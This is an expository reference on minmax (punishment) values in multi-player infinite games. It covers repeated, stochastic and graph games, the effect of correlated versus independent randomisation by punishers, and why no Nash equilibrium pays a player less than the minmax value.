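# Minmax punishment values in multi-player infinite games: definition, computation and the bound on equilibrium payoffs

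## Infinite games, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is a model of a situation in which each player's payoff depends on the choices of all the players. An infinite game has no last move. Game theorists use such games to study relationships with no known end, such as those between firms that set prices in the same market year after year, or between computers that share a network under a common protocol. The players may all want to keep to an agreement, but nobody outside the game enforces it, so they have to enforce it themselves by treating a player who breaks it worse than before. A player's minmax value, or punishment value, measures how bad that treatment can get, and so limits which agreements can last.

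No real interaction lasts forever, but there are two reasons to model some of them as infinite games. The first is that the number of rounds can be hard to bound. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) gives the example of a hydroelectric dam that must meet every request for power. The dam will close one day, but it is hard to say how many requests it could receive before then. The second reason is that threats of punishment can lose their force when everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can be punished after that round, so the players may as well play it as if they were meeting only once, and threats meant to influence the round before it can then fail too. An infinite game has no last round, so this argument does not apply.

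### Repeated, stochastic and graph games

The game is played in stages numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the basic model there are finitely many players, each with a finite set of actions, and all of them choose an action simultaneously at every stage. A *history* is a finite record of what has happened so far, and a *play* is a complete infinite record. The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of stages. Two players with two actions each can produce 4 histories in one stage, 64 in three and more than a million in ten.

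In a *repeated game* the players face the same one-shot game, the *stage game*, at every stage. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Brice's version, two prisoners must each confess or deny. If both deny, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. Counting years of freedom out of the next ten turns the sentences into payoffs, with Player 1's payoff written first:

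| | Player 2 denies | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 denies** | 9, 9 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1 confesses** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

The numbers are best read as points, because repeating the arrest forever makes little sense. In a single round, confessing gives a player 10 points rather than 9 if the other denies, and 5 rather than 0 if the other confesses. Yet both players score more if both deny than if both confess.

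In a *stochastic game*, unlike in a repeated game, what happens at one stage can change the stage game that comes next. The game has a *state*, and the current state and the players' actions together determine the stage payoffs and the probabilities of the possible next states. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game.

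The Big Match is a small stochastic game with a large literature, and Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) use it as a test case in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*. At each stage Player 2 picks 0 or 1, and Player 1 tries to predict the pick and earns a point for being right. As long as Player 1 predicts 0, the game goes on. The first time Player 1 predicts 1, the game moves to a state that it never leaves, where Player 1 receives 1 at every later stage if that prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong.

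In a *turn-based game on a graph*, the players never move at the same time. Brice compares it to snakes and ladders with one token that all the players share. The token sits on a vertex, which is a point of the graph. Each vertex belongs to one player, who decides where the token goes next. For example, suppose a graph has three vertices, a, b and c. Player 1 owns a and can leave the token there or send it to b. Player 2 owns b and can leave the token there or send it to c, where it stays forever. Both players get 1 if the token reaches c and 0 if it does not.

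These models overlap. A repeated game is a stochastic game with one state. A graph game is a stochastic game whose states are the vertices, where only the owner's choice matters at each vertex and transitions are deterministic. If payoffs may depend on the whole play, repeated games also cover every stochastic game with deterministic transitions, as Flesch and Solan (2022) point out in *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs*. This is because the starting state and the past actions determine the current state. For computation, it is usually still better to keep the states explicit, since even a game with five states has infinitely many histories.

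### Strategies

A *pure action* is a definite choice, such as "confess". A *mixed action* is a probability distribution over the available actions, such as "confess with probability 1/3". A *strategy* specifies a mixed action for every history. Formally, a strategy of player i is a function σᵢ : H → Δ(Aᵢ), where H is the set of histories and Δ(Aᵢ) is the set of player i's mixed actions. In a graph game, a strategy only needs to cover the histories that end at a vertex the player owns. A *strategy profile* σ lists one strategy for each player, and σ₋ᵢ lists the strategies of everyone except player i.

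"Every possible history" includes histories that the strategy itself would never produce. For example, the grim trigger strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is to deny as long as both players have always denied, and to confess forever once anyone has confessed. If both players adopt it, nobody ever confesses, so the second instruction is never carried out. It still matters because it determines what would happen to a player who confessed. In this theory, a threat is an instruction of this kind, for a history that the players want to avoid.

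A *stationary* strategy depends only on the current state. A repeated game has only one state, so a stationary strategy plays the same mixed action in every period. Such strategies are easy to write down, but players cannot use them to punish a deviation, because the deviation does not change the state.

Unless stated otherwise, we make the standard assumptions that all players see all past actions and that they randomise independently.

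Players observe each other's past actions but not the probabilities used to choose them. If a player confesses when the agreement requires denying, everyone knows at once that the player deviated. But if the agreement requires the player to choose between the two by tossing a fair coin, a single confession doesn't show whether the player followed it.

Independence means that the probabilities of the players' choices multiply. If two players each toss a fair coin to choose left or right, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. They cannot always choose the same side while keeping that side unpredictable to a third player. To do so, they would need a shared coin that the third player cannot see.

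A strategy profile and a starting state determine the probability of every history, and these probabilities determine a probability distribution over plays. A player's expected payoff is the average payoff under that distribution.

### Payoffs over an infinite play

The sum of infinitely many stage payoffs is usually infinite, so game theorists score a play in other ways. Write rₜ for a player's payoff at stage t. The *discounted payoff* is

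λr₁ + λ(1−λ)r₂ + λ(1−λ)²r₃ + …

for some weight λ greater than 0 and at most 1. The current stage gets the share λ and the whole future gets the share 1−λ. The weights add up to 1, so a player who earns 5 at every stage has a discounted payoff of 5, whatever λ may be. A small λ describes a patient player.

Discounting notation varies enough to cause mistakes. Hansen and colleagues weight the present by λ, as above. *The Modified Stochastic Games* (2017) instead weights the future by λ and the present by 1−λ. Many texts write δ for the weight on the future. Brice writes β and omits the factor 1−β in front of the sum, so a constant payoff of 5 has the value 5/(1−β) rather than 5.

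The *long-run average payoff* is the limit of (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n as n grows. This limit may not exist. For example, if a player earns 1 for one stage, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on, the running average keeps rising to roughly 2/3 after each run of ones and falling to 1/3 after each run of zeros. Papers usually handle this by using either the lowest level to which the average keeps returning (the limit inferior, here 1/3) or the highest (the limit superior, here 2/3). *Feedback autocratic strategies in stochastic games* (2026) uses the limit inferior, while *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (Flesch and Solan, 2022) uses the limit superior.

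To see how far the two criteria can differ, let Player 1 confess at every stage of the repeated prisoner's dilemma while Player 2 follows the grim trigger. Player 1 earns 10 at the first stage and 5 at every stage after that. The discounted payoff is

10λ + 5(1−λ) = 5 + 5λ,

which is 9.5 for λ = 0.9, 7.5 for λ = 0.5 and 5.5 for λ = 0.1. The average over the first n stages is 5 + 5/n, so the long-run average is 5, and the gain from the first stage has vanished completely. Denying for ever would have paid Player 1 a steady 9 under either criterion. The breach therefore pays only if 5 + 5λ exceeds 9, that is, if λ is above 4/5. Under the long-run average it never pays.

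Neither criterion suits every goal. A dam's operators, for example, may care only that it never floods. The most general approach assigns a number fᵢ(p) to each whole play p. Flesch and Solan require only that fᵢ be bounded and Borel-measurable, a mild technical condition under which expected payoffs are well defined. Discounted and average payoffs are special cases, and so are objectives that a player either achieves or does not. Two such objectives, reachability and safety, appear in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (2026). Reachability requires the token to visit a target at least once, and safety requires it never to leave a safe region.

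A payoff is *prefix-independent* if any two plays that agree from some stage onwards give the same payoff. The long-run average has this property because replacing a stage payoff of 9 with 10 at the first stage adds only 1/n to the average over n stages, and 1/n goes to zero. The discounted payoff lacks it, since the same replacement adds λ. Reachability and safety also lack it, because a single early visit to the target, or a single early lapse in safety, can determine the payoff.

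Early moves can still matter when the payoff is prefix-independent. Prefix-independence means that plays with the same tail give the same payoff, but a player who makes an early mistake may no longer be able to reach the same tail. In the Big Match with the long-run average payoff, for example, if Player 1 wrongly predicts 1 at the first stage, the game moves to a state where Player 1 receives 0 at every later stage.

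Definitions of this property also vary slightly. Flesch and Solan call the property just described tail-measurability. Brice's definition for graph games allows the beginning of a play to be deleted, which is closer to the stronger condition that Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2021) call shift-invariance in *Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs*. Their example of a set that is tail-measurable but not shift-invariant is the set of plays in which the action 1 occurs only finitely often at even-numbered stages. Changing finitely many moves never takes a play out of this set, but deleting the first move can, because every later move then shifts by one stage and the moves at odd stages end up at even ones. The long-run average satisfies both conditions, so for most purposes the difference doesn't matter.

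### Equilibrium

A strategy profile is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Writing uᵢ(σ) for player i's expected payoff, the condition is

uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σ)

for every player i and every alternative strategy τᵢ. Two players who both follow the grim trigger are in Nash equilibrium whenever λ is at most 4/5, since a first confession at any later stage leads to the same comparison as a confession at the start.

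In an *ε-equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Infinite games need this tolerance because a best strategy may not exist. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues describe a game in which one player chooses 0 or 1 at every stage. The payoff is the long-run frequency of 1s (its limit superior), except that a frequency of exactly 1 gives a payoff of 0. The player can get arbitrarily close to 1 but cannot reach it, so no strategy is best. The game therefore has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above zero but no Nash equilibrium.

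A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories it never reaches. In the token example on a, b and c, suppose that Player 1 keeps the token at a forever because Player 2 plans to keep it at b. Both get 0 and neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame-perfect, because if the token arrived at b, Player 2 would do better to send it on to c. The profile in which both players move the token forward is subgame-perfect. Flesch and Solan note that in some stochastic games even a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium does not exist.

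Brice gives a more familiar example of a threat that nobody would want to carry out. A car park has a single entrance, too narrow for two cars. The drivers agree on who goes first, and that if anyone jumps the queue, all the other cars will stop for good. This threat is enough to make the agreement a Nash equilibrium, although the drivers who stopped would presumably be stuck too.

It is fair to doubt that the players would really punish a queue-jumper for ever, but we first need to know how severely they can punish one. A player who would gain from breaking an agreement even under the worst punishment has no reason to keep it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the worst punishment is easy to identify. The other player confesses for ever, and the deviator gets at most 5 a stage from then on. The worst punishment is much harder to identify when there are several punishers, mixed actions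 and a state that changes.

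## What the minmax value is, and how the punishers may randomise

A punishment is more severe the less the punished player can still earn under it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who confesses forever holds a player to 5 a stage. If the opponent confessed only every other stage, the player could confess throughout and average 7.5. The minmax value is the most the player can earn under the severest punishment.

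### The definition

Let uᵢ(s, σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be player i's expected payoff when the game starts in state s, player i uses the strategy σᵢ and the punishers, meaning all the other players, use the strategies σ₋ᵢ. The *minmax value* of player i at s is

vᵢ(s) = inf over σ₋ᵢ of sup over σᵢ of uᵢ(s, σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

The supremum over σᵢ is the most that player i can earn against fixed strategies of the punishers. The infimum over σ₋ᵢ is the lowest level to which the punishers can bring that amount by choosing their strategies. Each punisher may randomise, but must do so independently of the others.

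The formula has an infimum and a supremum, rather than a minimum and a maximum, because a best strategy may not exist. For every ε above zero, the punishers have strategies that hold player i to at most vᵢ(s) + ε, and whatever strategies they use, player i has a reply that earns at least vᵢ(s) − ε. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2022), in *Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games*, give the example of a player who either wins or loses and whose minmax value is 1/2. Whatever strategies the opponents use, this player has a reply that wins with probability at least 1/2 − ε.

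A player's minmax value can vary from state to state. In the token game on a, b and c, Player 2's value is 0 at a, because Player 1 can keep the token there, but 1 at b, because Player 2 can send the token to c. Player 1's value is 0 at both a and b, because Player 2 can keep the token at b forever. If the payoff also depends on past states, the value can vary with the history. Flesch and Solan therefore define vᵢ(h) in the same way for every history h, taking h as already played and letting the players choose only how to continue.

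In the definition of the minmax value, player i replies to the punishers' strategies, not to the results of their coin tosses. If a punisher confesses with probability 1/3, player i knows this probability but has to act before seeing whether the punisher confesses. This suits the study of equilibrium, where each player's strategy must be a best reply to the others' strategies.

Second, the formula contains only player i's payoff, so the minmax value depends on what the punishers can do, whether or not they would want to do it. In the car park, the harm that the blocking drivers do to themselves does not affect the queue-jumper's minmax value.

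### What a player can guarantee

Swapping the infimum and the supremum gives the *maxmin value*,

mᵢ(s) = sup over σᵢ of inf over σ₋ᵢ of uᵢ(s, σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

For the maxmin value, player i picks a strategy first, and the opponents reply with whatever hurts player i most. Flesch and Solan describe the minmax value as the highest payoff that a player can defend, and the maxmin value as the highest payoff that a player can guarantee. A player can defend a payoff by tailoring the reply to the opponents' strategies, but guaranteeing it requires one strategy that works against every choice of strategies by the opponents.

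The maxmin value is never above the minmax value. If some strategy guarantees player i a payoff of 3, player i can use it against anything the punishers do, so they cannot hold player i below 3.

The two values can differ if nobody randomises. Suppose two players each choose 1 or 2, and Player 1 gets 0 if the choices match and 1 if they do not. If Player 1 knows Player 2's choice, Player 1 picks the other number and gets 1. If Player 2 knows Player 1's choice, Player 2 copies it and Player 1 gets 0. If both players may randomise, both values are 1/2, because a fair coin toss by either player gives Player 1 an average of 1/2 whatever the other player does.

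John von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928) that this always happens in a one-shot game with two players and finitely many actions. One step in his proof fails when there are two punishers.

Suppose that Player 1 has k actions. Against any mixed action of Player 2, each of these actions has an expected payoff, and the k payoffs together form a point in k-dimensional space. Let P be the set of all these points. P is *convex*, which means that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, because Player 2 can toss a biased coin to choose between two mixed actions. Player 1's expected payoffs are then the corresponding weighted average of the two points.

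Player 1's best reply earns the largest number on the list, so the minmax value v is the smallest possible value of this largest number. Let Q be the set of points whose coordinates are all below v. Q is also convex and has no point in common with P, so a flat surface (a line if k is 2, a plane if k is 3) separates the two sets. That is, there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, not all zero, and a constant c such that the weighted sum of the coordinates is at least c everywhere in P and at most c everywhere in Q.

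No weight can be negative, because the coordinates of points in Q can fall without limit, and a negative weight would then make the weighted sum on Q rise without limit. We can therefore rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Q contains points as close as we like to (v, …, v), where the weighted sum is v, so c is at least v, and so is the weighted sum everywhere in P. This means that Player 1 earns at least v, whatever Player 2 does, by playing each action j with probability wⱼ. The maxmin value is then at least v, and since it cannot be higher than the minmax value, the two are equal.

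Von Neumann's theorem is usually stated for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but the argument did not use Player 2's payoffs. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues credit Martin with showing that the equality also holds in infinite games with two players and finitely many actions, even if the payoff depends on the whole play.

### A game with two punishers

Now let three players each choose 1 or 2. Player 1 gets 0 if all three choices match and 1 otherwise. Players 2 and 3 are the punishers.

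| Punishers' choices | Player 1 chooses 1 | Player 1 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Both choose 2** | 1 | 0 |
| **They choose differently** | 1 | 1 |

Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to…*, call essentially the same game the duenna game. Two lovers who cannot communicate each go to either a garden bridge or a woodcutter's cottage, and a duenna chooses one place to watch. The lovers meet only if they choose the same place and the duenna watches the other. The duenna is Player 1, with the names of her two choices swapped.

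If the punishers may not randomise, the lowest payoff to which they can hold a player is the *pure minmax value*. If both punishers choose the same number, Player 1 chooses the other and gets a payoff of 1. If they choose different numbers, Player 1 gets 1 with either choice. Player 1's pure minmax value is therefore 1, the highest payoff in the game, so the punishers cannot punish Player 1 without randomising.

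Next, let them randomise independently. Player 2 chooses 1 with probability p and Player 3 chooses 1 with probability q. All three choices match with probability pq if Player 1 chooses 1, and with probability (1−p)(1−q) if Player 1 chooses 2. Player 1 picks whichever choice has the smaller chance of a match and earns

1 − min{pq, (1−p)(1−q)}.

The punishers want both chances to be large, but the product of the two chances is p(1−p) × q(1−q). Since x(1−x) is never above 1/4, this product is at most 1/16, so the two chances cannot both be above 1/4. Player 1 can therefore always earn at least 3/4. If both punishers toss fair coins, each chance is 1/4 and Player 1 earns 3/4 with either choice, so the minmax value is 3/4.

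The maxmin value is lower, at 1/2. Player 1 can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average of 1/2 when the punishers' choices agree and 1 when they differ. No mixed action guarantees more, because both punishers can pick the number that Player 1 is more likely to choose, which leaves Player 1 with at most 1/2.

Von Neumann's equality fails here because P is not convex. Write each point of P as the payoff from choosing 1 followed by the payoff from choosing 2. If both punishers choose 1, the point is (0, 1), and if both choose 2, it is (1, 0). To reach the midpoint (1/2, 1/2), they would have to both choose 1 with probability 1/2 and both choose 2 with probability 1/2, but independent punishers cannot raise both probabilities above 1/4. If each tosses a separate coin to choose between 1 and 2, the coins disagree half the time and the point is (3/4, 3/4).

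P is therefore not convex, so there may be no flat surface that separates it from Q. For any pair of mixed actions the punishers use, Player 1 has a reply worth at least 3/4, but no single mixed action is worth 3/4 against every pair. For example, Player 1 needs to choose 2 at least three-quarters of the time to get 3/4 against two punishers who always choose 1, and needs to choose 1 at least three-quarters of the time to get 3/4 against two punishers who always choose 2.

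### Punishers with a shared coin

The punishers could hold Player 1 to 1/2 if they shared a fair coin that Player 1 could not see. Both would choose 1 on heads and 2 on tails. Whatever Player 1 chose, all three choices would match half the time, so Player 1 would earn 1/2. They cannot push Player 1 any lower, because Player 1 can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a separate fair coin to choose between 1 and 2. Player 1's *correlated minmax value* is therefore 1/2. This value is the lowest payoff to which the opponents can hold a player when they may draw their joint action from any probability distribution and the player does not see the draw.

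The correlated minmax value equals the maxmin value, which is what Player 1 can guarantee against coordinated punishers. The two are equal because punishers who coordinate perfectly act as one "virtual" player, as Schulman and Vazirani (2019) put it in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*. Each combination of the punishers' choices is one action of the virtual player, so von Neumann's theorem applies to the resulting two-player game.

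Player 1 can guarantee exactly the same against independent ones. Once Player 1's mixed action is fixed, a shared coin only averages over combinations of the punishers' choices, and at least one combination is as bad for Player 1 as the average. The punishers can play that combination without any coin. For any player i in a one-shot game with finitely many actions, then,

maxmin value = correlated minmax value ≤ minmax value ≤ pure minmax value.

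The two inequalities hold because punishers with more ways to randomise can do at least as much harm as punishers with fewer. In symbols, the four values differ in the order of choice and in the set from which the punishers choose:

| Value | Formula for one stage | Matching game |
|---|---|---|
| Pure minmax | min over a₋ᵢ in A₋ᵢ of max over aᵢ of uᵢ | 1 |
| Minmax | min over x₋ᵢ in the product of the sets Δ(Aⱼ), j ≠ i, of max over aᵢ of uᵢ | 3/4 |
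| Correlated minmax | min over x₋ᵢ in Δ(A₋ᵢ) of max over aᵢ of uᵢ | 1/2 |
| Maxmin | max over xᵢ in Δ(Aᵢ) of min over a₋ᵢ in A₋ᵢ of uᵢ | 1/2 |

Here A₋ᵢ is the set of combinations of the punishers' actions, and Δ(A₋ᵢ) is the set of probability distributions on it, including those that require shared randomness. In an infinite game, strategies take the place of actions. For the pure value, the punishers may use only pure strategies. For the correlated value, their strategies may depend on shared random signals that player i does not see.

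Punishers can randomise jointly without communicating during the game. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) describes team-mates who meet in secret before play, write several joint plans, put each in an envelope and pick one envelope at random. They may not even need to meet to pick the envelope, because they will pick the same one if they have agreed in advance to feed the reading of a common clock into the same random number generator. This works as a punishment only if Player 1 cannot run the generator too.

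A shared coin matters more as the number of punishers grows. Suppose that k punishers and Player 1 each choose 1 or 2, and Player 1 gets 0 if all k + 1 choices match and 1 otherwise. With a shared coin, the punishers still hold Player 1 to 1/2. If they toss separate fair coins, which is the best they can do independently, they all match Player 1 with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the minmax value is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. This is 7/8 for three punishers and more than 0.999 for ten.

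Schulman and Vazirani proved a limit on how much punishers lose by having no shared coin. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and call the gap between 1 and what the player earns the damage. If k punishers have m actions each, then without a shared coin they can do at least 1/mᵏ⁻¹ of the damage they could do with one. In the matching game with two punishers this fraction is 1/2, and the damage falls by exactly half, from 1/2 to 1/4. The proof shows how punishers can randomise independently and still give each combination of actions at least that fraction of its probability under any given coordinated plan. Having each punisher play each action as often as in the coordinated plan does not guarantee this.

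Authors use different names for these values. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) also calls the minmax value the threat value and the maxmin value the security value. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013), "minimax value" means the correlated value, so Player 1's minimax value in the matching game is 1/2 rather than 3/4. Linear programming finds the correlated value efficiently, while the independent value can be hard even to approximate.

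Papers on team games often take the punishers' side, which swaps the names "minmax" and "maxmin". In Farina's example, the team receives a payoff of 1 if all three choices match. The team's maxmin value is 1/4 and its minmax value is 1/2, so Player 1's minmax value is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 and Player 1's maxmin value is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

### Why repetition does not lower the value

If the three players repeat the matching game forever, the punishers can react to what Player 1 does and use their own past choices as signals to each other. But Player 1's minmax value is still 3/4, for both the discounted payoff and the long-run average, as long as everyone sees and remembers all past choices.

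The value is at most 3/4. If the punishers toss fresh fair coins at every stage, Player 1's expected payoff at each stage is 3/4, whatever Player 1 does.

To see that it is at least 3/4, take any strategies of the punishers and any history h. After h, Player 2 chooses 1 with some probability p(h), and Player 3 does so with some probability q(h). Player 1 knows the strategies and has seen h, and so knows both probabilities. Given h, the punishers randomise independently, so the one-stage calculation applies and one of Player 1's choices has an expected payoff of at least 3/4. If Player 1 makes such a choice after every history, the expected payoff is at least 3/4 at every stage. The expected discounted payoff is a weighted average of these stage payoffs, so it is also at least 3/4.

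The long-run average needs one more step, because a limit of averages can behave differently from the averages themselves. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, considers the difference between the player's payoff at each stage and the expected payoff at that stage given the history. These differences are bounded and uncorrelated and have mean zero, so by a version of the law of large numbers their average tends to zero with probability 1. Player 1's running average therefore cannot stay below 3/4 in the long run. Sorin's argument works for any repeated game in which the players see all past actions, with the minmax value of the stage game in place of 3/4.

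The punishers cannot do better by using an earlier move as their shared coin, because Player 1 sees that move too. Suppose they toss separate coins at odd stages and, at even stages, both repeat Player 2's choice from the stage before. They coordinate perfectly at even stages, but Player 1 knows what they will play, picks the other number and gets 1. Player 1 averages 3/4 at odd stages and 1 at even stages, or 7/8 overall, compared with 3/4 when the punishers toss fresh coins at every stage.

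Doing all their randomising before the game starts doesn't help the punishers either. Suppose Players 2 and 3 each privately draw a complete plan for the game. Each punisher's moves give Player 1 information only about that punisher's own plan. So if the two plans were independent at the start, they remain independent given everything Player 1 has seen, and Player 1 can still find a reply worth 3/4 at each stage.

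These arguments depend on Player 1 knowing as much about the past as the punishers do. Gossner and Hörner show that a signal only the punishers can see may act as a shared coin and lower the value. Forgetting can have a similar effect, because an early coin toss may still influence the punishers' moves after Player 1 has forgotten it. For players who remember only a limited number of recent stages, Bavly and Peretz (2019) prove in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* that the punishers' average correlation per stage is at most proportional to the ratio of their memory length to the punished player's. A player who remembers far more than the punishers can therefore defend nearly all of the stage game's minmax value. But Bavly and Peretz also cite an earlier result by Peretz that, for any fixed ratio of memory lengths, even if the player remembers ten times as much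 as the punishers, there are games in which the punishers can still push the player almost down to the correlated value.

The minmax value also depends on how the play is scored. Suppose that Player 1 wins if the three choices fail to match at infinitely many stages, and loses otherwise. At every stage, whatever has happened before, Player 1 can avoid a match with probability at least 3/4, and so can win the game with probability 1. The minmax value of this infinite game is therefore 1, although the value of each stage is still 3/4. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that a player who needs to win infinitely many stages always has a minmax value of either 0 or 1, and that it is 1 whenever the minmax probability of winning a single stage is above zero.

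## Why no equilibrium pays less, and when every payoff above the bound is possible

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. A best reply is worth at least the minmax value whatever the others play, so no Nash equilibrium gives a player less than that value. The folk theorem gives a converse for repeated games. If the players are patient enough, almost every payoff above the bound is an equilibrium payoff.

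### The proof of the bound

Let σ be a Nash equilibrium of a game that starts in state s, and pick any player i. Hold the opponents' strategies σ₋ᵢ fixed and let player i try every alternative strategy τᵢ. Then

uᵢ(s, σ) ≥ sup over τᵢ of uᵢ(s, τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

≥ inf over τ₋ᵢ of sup over τᵢ of uᵢ(s, τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ)

= vᵢ(s).

The first line holds by the definition of a Nash equilibrium. No alternative earns player i more than σᵢ does, so the supremum over all alternatives is no higher than the payoff from σᵢ. The second line holds because the infimum runs over options that include σ₋ᵢ, and an infimum is never above the value at any single option. The last line is the definition of the minmax value.

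The proof does not use stages, patience or the way a play is scored, so the bound holds in every game in this reference, including one-shot games. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) treats the bound as obvious and covers it in one sentence.

We also need to know vᵢ(s) to use the bound, and finding it is usually the hard part. In a repeated game where everyone sees all past actions, vᵢ(s) is the minmax value of the stage game. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 9, 10, 0 and 5, no Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives either player less than 5.

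In an ε-equilibrium, another strategy may earn player i up to ε more than σᵢ, so the first line of the proof holds only up to an error of ε. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives uᵢ(s, σ) ≥ vᵢ(s) − ε. Flesch and Solan use this bound for stochastic games with general payoffs. It also applies to games that have no exact equilibrium.

### Along the path of play

The bound applies to the payoff that a player expects at the start, which can be above the bound even when some outcomes fall below it. Suppose a player's minmax value is 0 after every history. An agreement begins with a random event that everyone sees, and the player then gets either 10 or −2, with equal probability. The player expects 4, well above the bound. But after the bad event, the player would do better to break the agreement and get about 0, so the agreement is not an equilibrium.

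More generally, in a Nash equilibrium σ the bound holds after every history that occurs with positive probability. Let h be such a history, let P(h) be its probability under σ, and let uᵢ(h, σ) be player i's expected payoff once h has occurred. Suppose that uᵢ(h, σ) were below vᵢ(h) by some d > 0. Player i could then follow σᵢ except after h, where player i would switch to a reply to σ₋ᵢ worth at least vᵢ(h) − d/2. The switch does not change the probability of h, and it affects player i's payoff only if h occurs. Player i would therefore gain at least P(h) × d/2 in expectation, which contradicts σ being an equilibrium.

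In an ε-equilibrium the same switch may gain up to ε, so the shortfall after h can be as large as ε/P(h). If ε is 0.01, this is 0.02 for a history that occurs half the time, but 1 for a history that occurs once in a hundred plays. An ε-equilibrium can thus treat a player quite badly after unlikely events. (If the game is discounted and we measure payoffs from the end of h onwards, the gain also shrinks by a factor of (1−λ)ⁿ, where n is the length of h. This makes no difference to an exact equilibrium, but it increases the shortfall that an ε-equilibrium allows.)

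After histories that play never reaches, a Nash equilibrium need not respect the bound at all. Aumann (2005), in *War and Peace*, his Nobel lecture, describes a game in which Rowena divides some money and Colin can cancel the division. Rowena's payoff comes first:

| | Colin acquiesces | Colin punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena divides evenly** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Rowena divides greedily** | 100, 1 | 0, 0 |

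In a single round, Rowena divides greedily and Colin acquiesces. If they repeat the game, Colin can threaten to punish Rowena forever once she has been greedy. She would then get 100 once and 0 in every later round, which is worth 100λ, compared with 10 for dividing evenly forever. If λ is at most 1/10, the threat keeps the division even.

Colin's own minmax value is 1, because he can always get at least 1 by acquiescing. If he carried out the threat, he would get 0 at every stage, which is below his minmax value. The threat is still part of a Nash equilibrium because Rowena never triggers it. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, covered in a later section, excludes such threats.

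### Why the bound is not a guarantee

In a two-player repeated game, a player can always guarantee at least the minmax value, because it equals the maxmin value. With more players, a player may be unable to guarantee the minmax value, even though no Nash equilibrium gives them less. In the matching game, where Player 1 wants to avoid a three-way match, every Nash equilibrium gives Player 1 at least 3/4, but Player 1 can guarantee only 1/2.

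For example, suppose Player 1 always chooses 1 because they expect the other two to toss fair coins. This is a best reply to fair coins and is worth 3/4. But if the other two also always choose 1, Player 1 gets 0 and would have been safer tossing a coin.

Opponents who know Player 1's strategy can still hold Player 1 to 1/2 at every stage of the repeated game, even if Player 1 tries to learn their habits.

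The assumption of equilibrium raises the lower bound on player 1's payoff from 1/2 to 3/4. Aumann explains equilibrium as play that is rational for each player when each knows the actions and plans of the others, so player 1 replies to what the others really do. A player who meets strangers or has misjudged the opponents is not in equilibrium and may well get less than the minmax value.

The distinction also matters for reading statements of the folk theorem. Aumann calls an outcome cooperative if no player can guarantee a better one, and says that the equilibrium outcomes of the repeated game are exactly the cooperative outcomes of the stage game. This is true for two players but, taken literally, false for three players who randomise independently, because it would admit outcomes of the matching game that give Player 1 a payoff of only 1/2. The correct condition is that no player can *defend*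 a better outcome.

### How the bound depends on the kind of equilibrium

The second line of the proof holds because the opponents' equilibrium strategies belong to the set over which we take the infimum. If the opponents can coordinate in ways that this set excludes, the bound can fail.

To see this in the matching game, let the punishers, Players 2 and 3, each get 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. If everyone tosses a separate fair coin, each player's two choices are equally good, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. The payoffs are 3/4 for Player 1, which is exactly the bound, and 1/4 for each of the others.

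Now add a mediator, who tosses a fair coin that only Players 2 and 3 can see and advises both of them to choose 1 on heads and 2 on tails. Player 1 chooses 1 or 2 with equal probability. If everyone does this, nobody can gain by doing otherwise:

- As before, the hidden coin makes both choices worth 1/2 to Player 1.
- Player 2 knows that Player 3 will follow the advice. Following it too gives Player 2 an even chance of a three-way match, and ignoring it makes a match impossible. The same holds for Player 3.

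This is a *correlated equilibrium*, which *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* defines as a probability distribution over joint actions under which no player would rather play something else after learning their own part of the draw. All three players get 1/2. For player 1, this is 1/4 below the Nash bound, but player 1 has no better reply.

The proof still works for correlated equilibria if we take the infimum over all joint distributions of the opponents' actions, and the bound becomes the correlated minmax value. If we require every player to use a pure strategy, the infimum runs over a smaller set and the bound rises to the pure minmax value. In one pure-strategy equilibrium of the matching game, Player 1 chooses 1 and the others choose 2. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1, and neither of the others can produce a match alone.

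| Kind of equilibrium | Lower bound on a player's payoff | Player 1 in the matching game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, pure strategies | pure minmax value | 1 |
| Nash | minmax value | 3/4 |
| ε-equilibrium | minmax value − ε | 3/4 − ε |
| Correlated | correlated minmax value | 1/2 |

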